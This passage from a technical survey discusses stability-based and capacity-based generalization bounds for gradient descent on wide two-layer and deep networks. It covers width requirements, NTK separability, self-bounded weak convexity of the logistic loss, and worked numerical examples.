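One is the distance between paired runs. Richards and Kuzborskij bounded it by the sum of the runs' distances from the start, which is of order $\sqrt{\eta T}$. This bound does not use the fact that the runs share all but one example. In each step, the differing example can separate the runs by only $\eta/n$ times a gradient, whose length is at most of order $\sqrt{\eta T}$. Over $T$ steps this adds up to order $(\eta T)^{3/2}/n$, as long as the updates from the shared examples do not amplify the separation. Because the amplification depends on $\rho$, which depends on the distance, the proof uses induction over the steps. If the runs have been close so far, the curvature between them is small, so they stay close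 for one more step.

For the tanh example with $n = 10{,}000$ and $\eta T = 100$, the new bound on the distance is about 1 instead of 20. The width needed for the gap falls to order

$$\frac{(\eta T)^5}{n^2} + (\eta T)^2,$$

which is about $10^4$ neurons. The constants matter here. With the values for the tanh network, Lei and colleagues' explicit condition asks for about 570,000 neurons, and Richards and Kuzborskij's asks for hundreds of millions. The bounds on the gap differ too. Lei and colleagues' is about 0.2 times the average training loss along the path, and the earlier one is about 6.5 times that loss.

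The other distance, between the iterates and the target $u$, enters the bound on the training loss. The old estimate lets it grow like $\sqrt{\eta T}$. Lei and colleagues choose $u$ to minimize $L(u) + \lambda\|u - w_0\|^2$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta T)$. The convergence proof implies that the weights can drift far from $u$ only if their training loss falls well below the loss of $u$. By stability, the training loss is close to the test loss, so the drift must be small if the test loss of the iterates never drops below that of $u$. For $\eta T$ of order $\sqrt n$ and a target at bounded distance from the start, the iterates stay at a bounded average distance from $u$.

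The error from non-convexity is then of order $\sqrt{\eta T/m}$ instead of $(\eta T)^{3/2}/\sqrt m$, and a width of order $(\eta T)^3$ brings it down to $1/(\eta T)$. The resulting excess risk is of order

$$\frac{\eta T}{n}\,L(w^*) + \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = \min_u\Big\{L(u) + \frac{\|u-w_0\|^2}{\eta T}\Big\} - L(w^*).$$

Lei and colleagues assume that $\Lambda$ is at most of order $(\eta T)^{-r}$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1. The case $r = 1$ applies when the best weights lie at a bounded distance from the start, and a smaller $r$ describes a target that is harder to approximate. If $L(w^*) = 0$, the term that grows with training time disappears, so training can run longer and the rate improves. For $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants:

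| Setting | Excess risk | Training time | Width, 2021 | Width, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, $r = 1$ | $n^{-1/2} = 0.01$ | 100 | $10^{10}$ | $10^6$ |
| Noisy labels, $r = 1/2$ | $n^{-1/3} \approx 0.05$ | 460 | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^8$ |
| $L(w^*) = 0$, $r = 1$ | $n^{-1} = 0.0001$ | 10,000 | $10^{20}$ | $10^{12}$ |

Lei and colleagues place their result outside the NTK regime because the step size does not have to shrink with $n$ or $m$. But the width still keeps the network close to linear. At $m = 10^6$ and $\eta T = 100$, the tanh network differs from its linear approximation by at most 0.04 anywhere training can reach.

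The theorem assumes that no iterate before the last has an expected test loss below that of $u$. Lei and colleagues argue that this is a mild assumption, because if it fails, some iterate already has a very small excess risk. But that iterate need not be the final one, and a user would have to find it. Wang, Lei and colleagues removed the assumption in *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, the 2025 journal version of their 2023 preprint. They observed that no iterate can have a test loss below $L(w^*)$, so its test loss can be at most $\Lambda$ below that of $u$, and the bound already contains $\Lambda$.

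### Stochastic gradient descent

The 2021 proof requires that the training loss never rise, which SGD does not guarantee. Each SGD step also uses a single example, whose residual can be much larger than the average. Lei and colleagues therefore bound each example's residual by its initial size plus the distance of the weights from initialization. They prove by another induction that this distance remains of order $\sqrt{\eta T}$ if the width is of order $(\eta T)^3$. For SGD, the bound on the generalization gap alone requires this width.

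With noisy labels and $r = 1$, SGD takes about $n$ steps of size about $1/\sqrt n$, and it saves as many gradient computations relative to full gradient descent as it does on convex losses. With $L(w^*) = 0$, SGD can keep a constant step size and reaches a rate of $1/n$ after about $n$ steps, while gradient descent computes about $n^2$ gradients to reach the same rate. The guarantee covers the test loss averaged over all iterates, not the last iterate alone.

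### Other network scalings

Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to the scaling $1/m^c$ with $c$ between $\frac12$ and 1. A larger $c$ makes the loss flatter in every direction. The smoothness constant $\beta$ is of order $m^{1-2c}$, so a larger $c$ permits larger steps. At distance $r$ from the start, $\rho$ is at most of order $m^{-c}(1 + m^{1/2-c}\,r)$. Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger $c$ requires less width, since the width needed for the test loss is of order $(\eta T)^{3/(2c)}$. At $\eta T = 100$, this is $10^6$ neurons for $c = \frac12$ and $10^3$ for $c = 1$.

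That conclusion depends on how long the best weights are. They assume that $\|w^*\| \le m^{1/2-\mu}$ for some $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and the smallest width for which they can prove an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ is

$$m \asymp n^{\frac{3}{2(6\mu + 2c - 3)}}.$$

With $\mu$ fixed, this falls as $c$ rises. But outputs of constant size need weights with a length of order $m^{c-1/2}$, which corresponds to $\mu = 1 - c$. If the length stays fixed instead, the outputs shrink as $c$ rises. For $n = 10{,}000$ and a tanh network that starts at zero:

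| $c$ | Width if $\|w^*\| \le 1$ | Largest output of that network | Width if outputs keep their size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10^6$ | 1 | $10^6$ |
| 0.6 | $10^5$ | 0.32 | $10^{10}$ |
| 0.7 | $2 \times 10^4$ | 0.14 | $10^{30}$ |
| 1 | $10^3$ | 0.03 | not covered |

For targets of constant size, the theorem requires a wider network as $c$ increases, and it gives no such rate when $c \ge \frac34$. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when $c > \frac34$ their conditions restrict the functions the network can represent. They add that the general bound, which assumes nothing about the length of $w^*$, still holds there.

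They also say that under-parameterization suffices for some combinations of $c$ and $\mu$, while others require over-parameterization. By under-parameterization they mean fewer neurons than examples. With 10,000 examples, a network with 1,000 neurons and 3,072 input coordinates is under-parameterized in this sense, even though it has about three million trainable weights. Over-parameterization is necessary only to satisfy the theorem's conditions, since they prove no lower bound showing that narrower networks fail.

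### Three layers

Wang and colleagues also analysed a network with two hidden layers of width $m$, each scaled by $1/m^c$, and a smooth non-linear activation. Gradient descent trains the weights of both hidden layers. Richards and Rabbat's three-layer result had required a linear first activation.

The two trained layers multiply each other, so the smoothness constant $\beta$ grows with the size of the weights. Bounding it directly would be circular, because the step size must be below $1/(2\beta)$ to keep the weights from moving far, but $\beta$ is bounded only if the weights have not moved far. Wang and colleagues start with a crude bound, that after $t$ steps the weights have moved by at most $\eta t\,m^{2c-1}$. In a wide enough network, this bounds $\beta$ by a constant. The usual argument then improves the bound on the movement to order $\sqrt{\eta t}$, and the rest of the proof follows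 the two-layer case.

For an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, Wang and colleagues need $\mu \ge \frac12$ and, when $c \ge \frac{9}{16}$, a width of order $(\eta T)^4$. At $\mu = \frac12$ the training time $\eta T$ must be of order $\sqrt n$, so the width is of order $n^2$. For 10,000 examples this is $10^8$ neurons per layer, and the matrix between the hidden layers has $10^{16}$ weights. For smaller $c$ the width is of order $(\eta T)^{1/(4c-2)}$, which for the same 10,000 examples is $10^{10}$ at $c = 0.55$ and grows without limit as $c$ approaches $\frac12$. At $c = \frac12$ the bound on the movement of the weights contains a term that grows like $2^t$, and they leave this case open.

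The condition $\mu \ge \frac12$ limits the result further, because it means the best weights have norm at most 1. With such weights and a tanh activation, the three-layer network's output is at most $m^{1-2c}$ in absolute value. For $m = 10^8$, this bound is 0.1 at $c = \frac{9}{16}$ and $10^{-8}$ at $c = 1$, so the $1/\sqrt n$ rate applies only when the best network predicts values close to zero.

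## Classification with polylogarithmic width (2020–2024)

The widths required by the squared-loss bounds all grow as a power of the training time. For classification with the logistic loss, polylogarithmic width is enough if the data satisfy a separation condition. Ji and Telgarsky proved this for two-layer ReLU networks in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019, published 2020), using a capacity bound instead of stability. Taheri and Thrampoulidis later reached polylogarithmic width through stability, for smooth activations, with a generalization gap that shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms.

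### Data that the initial gradients separate

Both results rest on NTK separability. The data are NTK-separable with margin $\gamma$ if there is a unit vector $v$ in weight space such that

$$y\,\langle \nabla f_{w_0}(x), v\rangle \ge \gamma$$

for almost every example $(x, y)$, with labels $y = \pm1$. To first order, moving the weights a distance $r$ along $v$ shifts every output by at least $r\gamma$ towards its correct sign. The logistic loss falls exponentially in the output times the label, so if the network starts with outputs of zero, a training loss of $\epsilon$ takes a distance of about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, this is 46 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 92 for $\epsilon = 0.0001$. The logarithm in this distance is the source of the polylogarithmic widths.

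Ji and Telgarsky show that data a linear classifier separates with margin $\gamma_0$ are also NTK-separable, with margin $\gamma_0/2$ for a ReLU network. The proof assigns the linear classifier's direction to every neuron, and the factor of $1/2$ appears because only about half the neurons are active on any given input. They define the margin for an infinitely wide network and show that, with probability $1-\delta$, the margin of a random network of width $m$ on $n$ training points is smaller by at most about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/\delta)/m}$.

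### The capacity bound of Ji and Telgarsky

Their theorem covers gradient descent on the first layer with scaling $1/\sqrt m$, inputs of length 1 and a constant step size of at most 1. For a target training loss $\epsilon$, let

$$\lambda = \frac4\gamma\Big(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)} + \ln(4/\epsilon)\Big), \qquad m \ge \frac{4096\,\lambda^2}{\gamma^6}.$$

Within $2\lambda^2/(\eta\epsilon)$ steps, the average training loss is then at most $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1 - 4\delta$, the iterate with the lowest training loss misclassifies a new example with probability at most

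$$2\epsilon + \frac{16\big(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)} + \ln(4/\epsilon)\big)}{\gamma^2\sqrt n} + 6\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The width depends on $n$ and $\epsilon$ only through logarithms, but since $\lambda$ contains $1/\gamma$, it grows like $1/\gamma^8$.

The proof limits how far each neuron can move. In one step, a neuron's weights move by at most $\eta/\sqrt m$ times the average slope of the loss over the examples. In earlier proofs, the bound on the sum of these slopes grew like the square root of the number of steps. Ji and Telgarsky showed that $\eta$ times the sum stays below $4\lambda/\gamma$ for the whole run, where $\lambda$ depends on $n$ and $\epsilon$ only logarithmically. The slope of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself, so the neurons nearly stop moving as the loss falls.

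For $\gamma = 0.1$, $n = 10^7$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the required width is about $10^{15}$, and no neuron moves by more than about 0.0006. A ReLU neuron can switch on or off for a given input only if its initial value on that input was within about 0.0006 of zero, which is true of about 0.05% of neurons. The gradient features therefore stay almost the same, and $v$ still separates them.

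For the test error, Ji and Telgarsky bound the Rademacher complexity of all networks whose neurons stay this close to their initial weights. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs on $n$ points. In the example, the resulting term is 6.4, which is uninformative because a probability is never above 1. The term drops below 1 at about 450 million examples.

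### A loss whose slope vanishes with it

Taheri and Thrampoulidis put the same property of the logistic loss into the curvature bound. Write $q$ for the output times the label and $s = e^{-q}$. The slope of the loss has size $s/(1+s)$, and the loss is $\ln(1+s)$. Both are zero at $s = 0$, and the derivative of the first, $1/(1+s)^2$, never exceeds that of the second, $1/(1+s)$. Hence

$$|\text{slope}| \le \text{loss}.$$

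The slope and the loss are nearly equal for a confident correct prediction, at 0.00669 and 0.00672 when $q = 5$. The inequality is loose for a badly wrong prediction, since the slope is about 1 and the loss about 10 when $q = -10$.

For the two-layer network with inputs of length at most 1, the negative curvature from each example is at most $B_2/\sqrt m$ times the slope on that example, where $B_2$ is the activation's largest second derivative. Replacing each slope by the loss and averaging over the examples gives

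$$\nabla^2 L_S(w) \succeq -\kappa\,L_S(w)\,I, \qquad \kappa = \frac{B_2}{\sqrt m}.$$

Taheri and Thrampoulidis call this self-bounded weak convexity. The weak convexity constant at $w$ is $\rho = \kappa L_S(w)$, so it shrinks as the training loss falls.

Suppose a tanh network with 10,000 neurons trains for 10,000 steps of size 1, and its training loss after $t$ steps is $1/t$. The 2021 bound gives $\rho \le 0.0077$ at every step, so the distance between two runs can grow by a factor of about $e^{77}$, or $10^{33}$. The bound that scales with the training loss gives $\rho \le 0.0077/t$, so the exponents from all the steps add up to 0.075 and the factor is 1.08.

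The squared loss lacks this property. Its slope is $\sqrt{2 \times \text{loss}}$, which exceeds the loss whenever the loss is below 2, and the curvature bound shrinks much more slowly as the loss falls.

### The loss between two good points

The expansion factor of a gradient step depends on the Hessian along the whole segment between two weight vectors, so a small loss at both ends is not enough. The loss could be high in between, and the bound on curvature would be weak there. Taheri and Thrampoulidis rule this out with a property they call generalized local quasi-convexity. If $\kappa\|w_1 - w_2\|^2 < 2$, then every point $v$ on the segment satisfies

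$$L_S(v) \le \frac{\max\{L_S(w_1), L_S(w_2)\}}{1 - \frac{\kappa}{2}\|w_1-w_2\|^2}.$$

A quasi-convex function never exceeds its larger endpoint value along a segment, so it satisfies this with a denominator of 1 however far apart the endpoints are.

The proof takes the highest point $p$ of the segment. If $p$ is an end, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the loss has zero slope along the segment at $p$. On the way from $p$ to $w_1$, the loss can fall only through downward curvature, which is at most $\kappa$ times the loss at each point, and the loss there is at most $L_S(p)$. By Taylor's theorem,

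$$L_S(w_1) \ge L_S(p) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,L_S(p)\,\|w_1 - p\|^2,$$

and rearranging gives the claim. Self-boundedness is essential here, because it makes the possible drop proportional to $L_S(p)$. With a constant $\rho$ the drop could be as large as $\frac\rho2\|w_1-p\|^2$ even when the ends have almost no loss.

For the tanh network with 10,000 neurons, the loss on the line segment between two weight vectors at distance 10 is at most 1.63 times the larger of the losses at the endpoints. The guarantee disappears at a distance of about 16, and this limit grows like $m^{1/4}$, where $m$ is the width. The width conditions come from this limit, because covering a distance $r$ requires $\sqrt{m}$ to exceed a multiple of $r^2$, so $m$ has to be at least of order $r^4$.

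Applying Taylor's theorem towards the nearer of the two endpoints would improve the constant from $\kappa/2$ to $\kappa/8$, so the same guarantee would hold up to twice the distance.

### Training stays near its starting point

The convergence proof compares gradient descent with fixed weights $u$, as in the earlier work. The convexity inequality for $L_S(w_t)$ fails by at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|w_t - u\|^2 \max_{v} L_S(v),$$

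where $v$ ranges over the segment between $w_t$ and $u$. If $\sqrt m \ge 2B_2\|w_t - u\|^2$, the factor in front of the maximum is at most $\frac14$, and by quasi-convexity the maximum is at most $\frac43$ of the higher end. The error is therefore at most a third of $L_S(w_t) + L_S(u)$. The part with $L_S(w_t)$ moves to the left-hand side of the inequality, where it only worsens a constant.

Richards and Rabbat's approximation term did not shrink with the loss, so they needed the width to grow with training time. Here the approximation error is a fixed fraction of the loss throughout training.

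What remains is to keep $\|w_t - u\|$ under control, which the proof does by induction. As long as the iterates have stayed within $3\|u - w_0\|$ of $u$, the convergence bound holds, and it implies that the next iterate is also within that distance. Assume that $\eta \le 1/\beta$, that $\|u - w_0\|^2$ is at least $\eta T L_S(u)$ and at least $\eta L_S(w_0)$, and that $\sqrt m \ge 18 B_2\|u-w_0\|^2$. Then

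$$L_S(w_T) \le \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_S(w_t) \le 2L_S(u) + \frac{5\|u-w_0\|^2}{2\eta T}, \qquad \|w_t - w_0\| \le 4\|u-w_0\|.$$

The earlier bounds on the distance travelled grew like $\sqrt{\eta T}$, but this one depends only on the distance to a good set of weights.

### The gap

To bound the generalization gap, Taheri and Thrampoulidis compare gradient descent on all $n$ examples with a run that leaves out example $i$. At each step, the omitted example adds at most $\eta B_1/n$ times its current loss to the distance between the runs, where $B_1$ is the largest slope of the activation. The shared examples multiply the distance by at most $1 + 2\eta\kappa M$, where $M$ is the larger of the two runs' training losses.

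Over the whole run, the growth exponent is thus at most $2\kappa$ times $\eta\sum_t L_S(w_t)$. The training bound limits that sum to a multiple of $\|u-w_0\|^2$ that does not depend on $T$, and the width condition $\sqrt m \ge 64B_2\|u-w_0\|^2$ then keeps the exponent below 1. The sum also limits the total contribution of the omitted examples. Averaging over $i$ and applying a lemma of Lei and Ying gives

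$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w_T) - L_S(w_T)\big] \le \frac{8B_1^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta T\,L_S(u) + 2\|u-w_0\|^2\big].$$

The 2021 bound grew in proportion to $\eta T/n$, but here each step adds less and less as the loss falls.

### The distance needed to fit the data

The bounds are useful if some $u$ close to $w_0$ has a small training loss. Taheri and Thrampoulidis express this through a decreasing function $g$. They assume that for almost every training set and every sufficiently small $\epsilon$, there are weights at distance $g(\epsilon)$ from $w_0$ with a training loss of at most $\epsilon$. Choosing $\epsilon = 1/T$ gives the width condition

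$$m \ge 64^2 B_2^2\; g(1/T)^4$$

and, for small enough step sizes,

$$L_S(w_T) \le \frac2T + \frac{5\,g(1/T)^2}{2\eta T}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[L(w_T) - L_S(w_T)\big] \le \frac{24\,B_1^2\,g(1/T)^2}{n}.$$

If $g(1/T)$ grows like $\log T$, the width is of order $\log^4 T$. With $T = n$, the expected test loss is of order $1/n$ up to logarithmic factors.

For NTK-separable data, $g(\epsilon) = (2C + \ln(1/\epsilon))/\gamma$ works, where $C$ bounds the outputs at initialization. Moving this far along $v$ raises every output by $2C + \ln(1/\epsilon)$ to first order. The initial output can cancel up to $C$ of this increase, and if the network is wide enough, the second-order error cancels at most another $C$. The width condition becomes $m \ge 64^2B_2^2(2C+\ln T)^4/\gamma^4$, which depends on the margin as $1/\gamma^4$ instead of Ji and Telgarsky's $1/\gamma^8$.

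The exponential tail of the loss matters for polylogarithmic width. If the loss falls only like $1/q^b$, the network's outputs must grow to about $T^{1/b}$ to bring it down to $1/T$. The generalization gap is then of order $T^{2/b}/n$ and the required width of order $T^{4/b}$, which is linear in the number of steps when $b = 4$.

### A tanh network on linearly separable data

In their simplest example, a unit vector $v^*$ separates the inputs with margin $\gamma$, the activation is the hyperbolic tangent and all first-layer weights start at zero. Half of the output weights are $+1$ and half are $-1$. Set the weights of each neuron to $\alpha v^*$ in the first half and $-\alpha v^*$ in the second, with

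$$\alpha = \frac{2\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\gamma\sqrt m}.$$

The tanh function is odd, so the two halves add up, and the output times the label is at least $\sqrt m\tanh(\alpha\gamma)$. For $m \ge 4\ln^2(1/\epsilon)$ the argument of the tanh is at most 1, where $\tanh z \ge z/2$. The output times the label is therefore at least $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which makes the loss at most $\epsilon$. The length of the weight vector is $\alpha\sqrt m$, so

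$$g(\epsilon) = \frac{2\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\gamma}$$

at any such width. The constants for this network are $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 \approx 0.77$.

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $n = T = 10{,}000$, we have $g(1/T) \approx 184$, the width condition requires about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ neurons, and the bound on the gap is about 81. This bound is uninformative, since a network that always outputs zero has a test loss of 0.69. At $n = T = 10^7$, the bound on the gap falls to about 0.25 with a width of $2.6 \times 10^{13}$.

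The formula with the constant 24 does not strictly apply to this example, because it also requires $\eta \le g(1)^2$, and here $g(1) = 0$. The general bound does not have this requirement. It gives $16\,g(1/T)^2/n$ plus a negligible term, for a total of 54 at 10,000 examples and 0.17 at $10^7$.

Much of the looseness comes from choosing $\epsilon = 1/T$, which is convenient for stating a rate. The general bound allows any $u$, and a closer $u$ with a higher loss often gives a better bound. In a very wide tanh network, weights of the form above at distance $r$ have a training loss of at most about $\ln(1 + e^{-\gamma r})$. The last three columns of this table use step size 1 and an $r$ chosen to make the general bound small.

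| $n = T$ | Width for $\epsilon = 1/T$ | Gap bound for $\epsilon = 1/T$ | Better distance $r$ | Width for that $r$ | Gap bound for that $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ | 81 | 27 | $1.3 \times 10^9$ | 1.7 |
| $10^5$ | $6.8 \times 10^{12}$ | 13 | 41 | $6.9 \times 10^9$ | 0.40 |
| $10^6$ | $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ | 1.8 | 60 | $3.1 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.08 |
| $10^7$ | $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.25 | 80 | $9.9 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.013 |

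With the better choice, the theorem becomes informative at about 100,000 examples. The bound on the training loss is then about 0.07, so the expected test loss is at most 0.48. This guarantee requires nearly seven billion neurons, although a linear classifier already solves the problem.

### What "polylogarithmic" promises

"Polylogarithmic" describes how the width grows with the number of examples when the margin stays fixed. Between 10,000 and $10^7$ examples, the stated width condition rises by a factor of 9, while a quadratic condition rises by a factor of a million. The required width can still be large. With the stated constants and $\gamma = 0.1$, it falls below the number of examples only at about $5 \times 10^{14}$ examples.

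The 2021 condition $\eta T\rho \le 1$ requires fewer neurons for short runs. At 10,000 steps it needs about 59 million, compared with 1.3 billion in the best case above, and the two requirements are equal a little beyond 100,000 steps. However, the 2021 bound on the gap is not useful at $T = n$ because it equals about 5.4 for every $n$.

The required width scales with the margin as $1/\gamma^4$ and the generalization gap as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving the margin multiplies the width by 16 and the gap by 4. The width condition also depends on the training time $T$, so the guarantees for a fixed network hold only for a limited training time. Taheri and Thrampoulidis acknowledge that this makes early stopping necessary for a bounded width, and leave open whether the dependence on $T$ can be removed. They report no experiments, so their work does not show how much narrower a network could be before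 the conclusions fail.

### How strong separability is

Requiring only a positive margin is a weak assumption, since Ji and Telgarsky show that any training set of $n$ examples has one if no two inputs are parallel, whatever the labels. But in the worst case the margin shrinks as an inverse power of $n$, and the width their theorem requires is then no longer polylogarithmic in $n$.

They prove that, with probability 0.9, random labels leave a margin of at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$. Then $1/\gamma^2$ is at least $20n$, so the factor $n$ cancels in Taheri and Thrampoulidis's bound on the gap, which exceeds 480 for every dataset size. The width condition grows at least like $n^2$. Unlike the bounds based on uniform stability, this one therefore depends on whether the labels are related to the inputs. The theorems for test loss require the same $\gamma$ to hold for almost every dataset the distribution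 can produce, which is a stronger condition than a positive margin on one training set.

No linear classifier can separate the noisy XOR distribution. The first two coordinates of an input are $(\pm1, 0)$ or $(0, \pm1)$, the other $d - 2$ are random signs, and the label is $+1$ if the first coordinate is nonzero. After scaling the inputs to length 1, Ji and Telgarsky find a margin of at least $1/(60d)$ for the ReLU, and Taheri and Thrampoulidis find $1/(800d)$ for the softplus. With standard normal weights, initial outputs are of order $\sqrt d$, so their theorem gives a test loss of order $d^3/n$ after about $n$ steps, with width of order $d^6$, up to logarithms.

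The constants are again large. For $d = 20$, the bound on the gap falls to 1 only at around $10^{13}$ examples, but the distribution has only about a million distinct points. The number of points doubles with each extra coordinate, so the bound becomes meaningful for large $d$.

The NTK is also not the best way to learn this kind of rule. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (Telgarsky, 2022) considers the closely related problem of learning the product of two signs among $d$. Any kernel method needs about $d^2/\epsilon$ examples to reach a test error of $\epsilon$, while networks that change their features can reach it with $d/\epsilon$. For $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 examples against 1,000. The paper reduces the ReLU width needed for the kernel rate from $1/\gamma^8$ to $1/\gamma^2$, with weights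 that move by up to order $\sqrt m$. Its proof of the $d/\epsilon$ rate requires a width of order $d^d$ and first-layer weights that can change length but not direction.

Taheri and Thrampoulidis describe their results as derived without an NTK analysis, and their proof never compares the network with its linear approximation. The width condition nevertheless keeps the two close. Within $4\|u-w_0\|$ of the start, the region that training can reach, they differ by at most $8B_2\|u-w_0\|^2/\sqrt m$, which the condition limits to $1/8$. At $u$ they differ by at most $1/128$. If the network starts with zero output and $u$ classifies every training example with a margin greater than $1/128$, the initial gradients already separate the data. At the widths the theorem covers, the assumption about $g$ is therefore little more general than NTK separability.

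With this approach, the width must depend somewhat on the margin. Ji and Telgarsky prove that with at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$ neurons, the initial gradients fail to separate four suitably chosen XOR points with probability one half. This lower bound on the width is far below the upper bound, since for 3,072 coordinates it rules out only networks of up to 13 neurons.

### What label noise does to the argument

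If a random 10% of labels are wrong, the best possible predictor has an expected logistic loss of 0.325. If the same input can occur with either label, no weights fit every training set, and $g(\epsilon)$ does not exist for small $\epsilon$. If all inputs differ, a wide enough network can fit the wrong labels too, but as $n$ grows, more of them lie close to correctly labelled points and the margin shrinks.

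The general bound still holds, because it allows any $u$, but it loses its advantage. It requires $\|u-w_0\|^2 \ge \eta T\,L_S(u)$, so if no weights within reach have a training loss below 0.325, the distance $\|u-w_0\|$ grows like $\sqrt{\eta T}$. For the tanh network, the width condition is then at least $257\,(\eta T)^2$ and the bound on the gap at least $7.8\,\eta T/n$. The required width is again quadratic in training time and the gap bound linear, as in 2021. At $n = 10{,}000$ and $\eta T = 100$, the gap bound is 0.078 with 2.6 million neurons, so the theorem is still informative for a run that stops early.

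A few bad examples do less damage. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, who extended polylogarithmic width to deep networks, let a fraction $p$ of the training set violate the margin. The achievable training loss then rises by $p$ times a quantity of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)} + \ln(1/\epsilon)}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, this factor is about 83, ignoring constants, so one bad example in a thousand adds 0.08 to the bound and one in ten makes the bound useless. They also considered the much weaker condition that points of different classes lie at least a fixed distance apart. Random labels can satisfy this condition, and the bounds on the test error then become vacuous.

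Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, analyzed two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss without assuming separable data. They compared the network with an infinitely wide model with fixed random features, chosen for the whole distribution instead of the sample. The error from finite width multiplies this model's loss, as the error from non-convexity does in Taheri and Thrampoulidis's proof. When some such model has a loss below the target $\epsilon$, a constant relative error is enough, and the required width depends only on the model's norm, raised to the eighth power. With noisy labels, the model's loss stays large, so the relative error has to shrink to about $\epsilon$. The required width is then of order $1/\epsilon^8$ if one knows how far to let the weights move from initialization, and $1/\epsilon^{40/3}$ otherwise. Ignoring constants,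 $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives $10^8$ and $2 \times 10^{13}$ neurons.

In exchange, the result holds for any distribution with bounded inputs. As the data, width and training time grow together, the test loss approaches the lowest that any predictor can reach. Richards and Kuzborskij proved their consistency result for the squared loss shortly afterwards, also with early stopping and polynomial width. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) gives one reason why stopping helps. Gradient descent effectively ignores randomly corrupted labels while the weights stay close to their initial values. In the paper's experiments, early-stopped networks assigned the correct class to training examples with corrupted labels.

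Ji and colleagues ran a small experiment to check whether the norms in such bounds are realistic. They froze the initial features of a wide network and trained a linear model on them to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits. They stopped when the norm of the weights divided by $\sqrt n$, which controls their bound on the gap, reached about one half. The test error was about 0.01 for the easy pair, 1 against 5, and 0.08 for the harder pair, 3 against 5. A norm of this size can give a non-vacuous bound, although the experiment trained only the linear model and not the network itself.

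Ji and colleagues also study whether early stopping is necessary. For one-dimensional inputs, they prove that a classifier that fits every noisy label, and does not behave too wildly between neighbouring points with the same label, cannot approach the lowest possible test loss. They do not extend this result to networks with high-dimensional inputs, and they note that some interpolating classifiers improve as the dimension grows.

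## Deep networks and ReLU activations (2021–2026)

The two-layer result of Taheri and Thrampoulidis assumes that gradient descent trains only one layer and that the activation has a bounded second derivative. Most practical networks have neither property. With several trained layers, the curvature bound grows with depth and with how far the weights move. With ReLU activations, there is no curvature bound, and most proofs use capacity bounds instead of stability.

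### How layers multiply

The Hessian of a two-layer network stays small because it splits into one block per neuron. In a network with a second hidden layer, each neuron in that layer receives a sum over all the neurons in the first. If the second layer's activation is curved, the second derivative with respect to the weights of two different first-layer neurons is usually not zero. The Hessian then no longer splits into these blocks, and the size of its entries depends on the weights in the other layers.

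A chain with one linear neuron per layer shows how strongly second derivatives can depend on the size of the weights. Its output is the input times the product $u_1u_2\cdots u_D$. For an input of 1, the second derivative in $u_1$ and $u_2$ is the product of all the other weights. With ten layers, this derivative is 1 if every weight is 1 and 256 if every weight is 2.

Wide networks at random initial weights behave much better, but the known bounds still multiply over layers. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, start from a bound that Liu and colleagues proved in 2020. If the weights start as independent standard normals and stay within a distance $R$ of their starting point, then with high probability

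$$\|\nabla^2 f_w(x)\| \le \frac{\beta_D\,R^{3D}}{\sqrt m},$$

where $D$ is the number of hidden layers and $\beta_D$ depends only on $D$. With three hidden layers, moving ten times as far makes this bound a billion times larger.

The bound on the network's slope also grows with depth. An $m \times m$ matrix of standard normals, divided by $\sqrt m$, can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 2. Multiplying this worst case over all $D$ layers gives a bound of $2^D$, although a typical signal is not stretched this much in every layer.

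### A stability bound for deep smooth networks

Taheri and colleagues study networks in which every hidden layer has width $m$ and scaling $1/\sqrt m$, and the activation is zero at zero and has first and second derivatives of at most 1. The logistic loss still has a slope no larger than the loss itself, so the training loss is again self-bounded weakly convex, now with $\kappa = \beta_D R^{3D}/\sqrt m$. This holds only within distance $R$ of the initial weights $w_0$, so the induction over training steps has to keep the iterates close to $w_0$ as well as to the comparison weights $u$.

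Let $R = \|u - w_0\|$, and suppose that $R^2$ is at least $\eta T L_S(u)$ and at least $\eta L_S(w_0)$. For small enough steps and a width of

$$m \ge 4\beta_D^2\,(6R)^{6D+4},$$

the theorem gives, with high probability over the initial weights,

$$L_S(w_T) \le \frac{4R^2}{\eta T}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[L(w_T) - L_S(w_T)\big] \le \frac{9R^2(G_0 + \frac14)^2}{n},$$

where $G_0$ bounds the slope of the network at its initial weights. The exponent comes from the convexity error, $\kappa$ times a squared distance of order $R^2$. Keeping $R^{3D+2}/\sqrt m$ below a constant requires $m$ to exceed a multiple of $R^{6D+4}$.

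If the data are NTK-separable with margin $\gamma$, then $R$ is of order $(\log T)/\gamma$. After about $n$ steps, the expected test loss is of order $e^{O(D)}/(\gamma^2 n)$, regardless of the width. Taheri and colleagues knew of no earlier width-independent bound for multi-layer networks trained by gradient descent.

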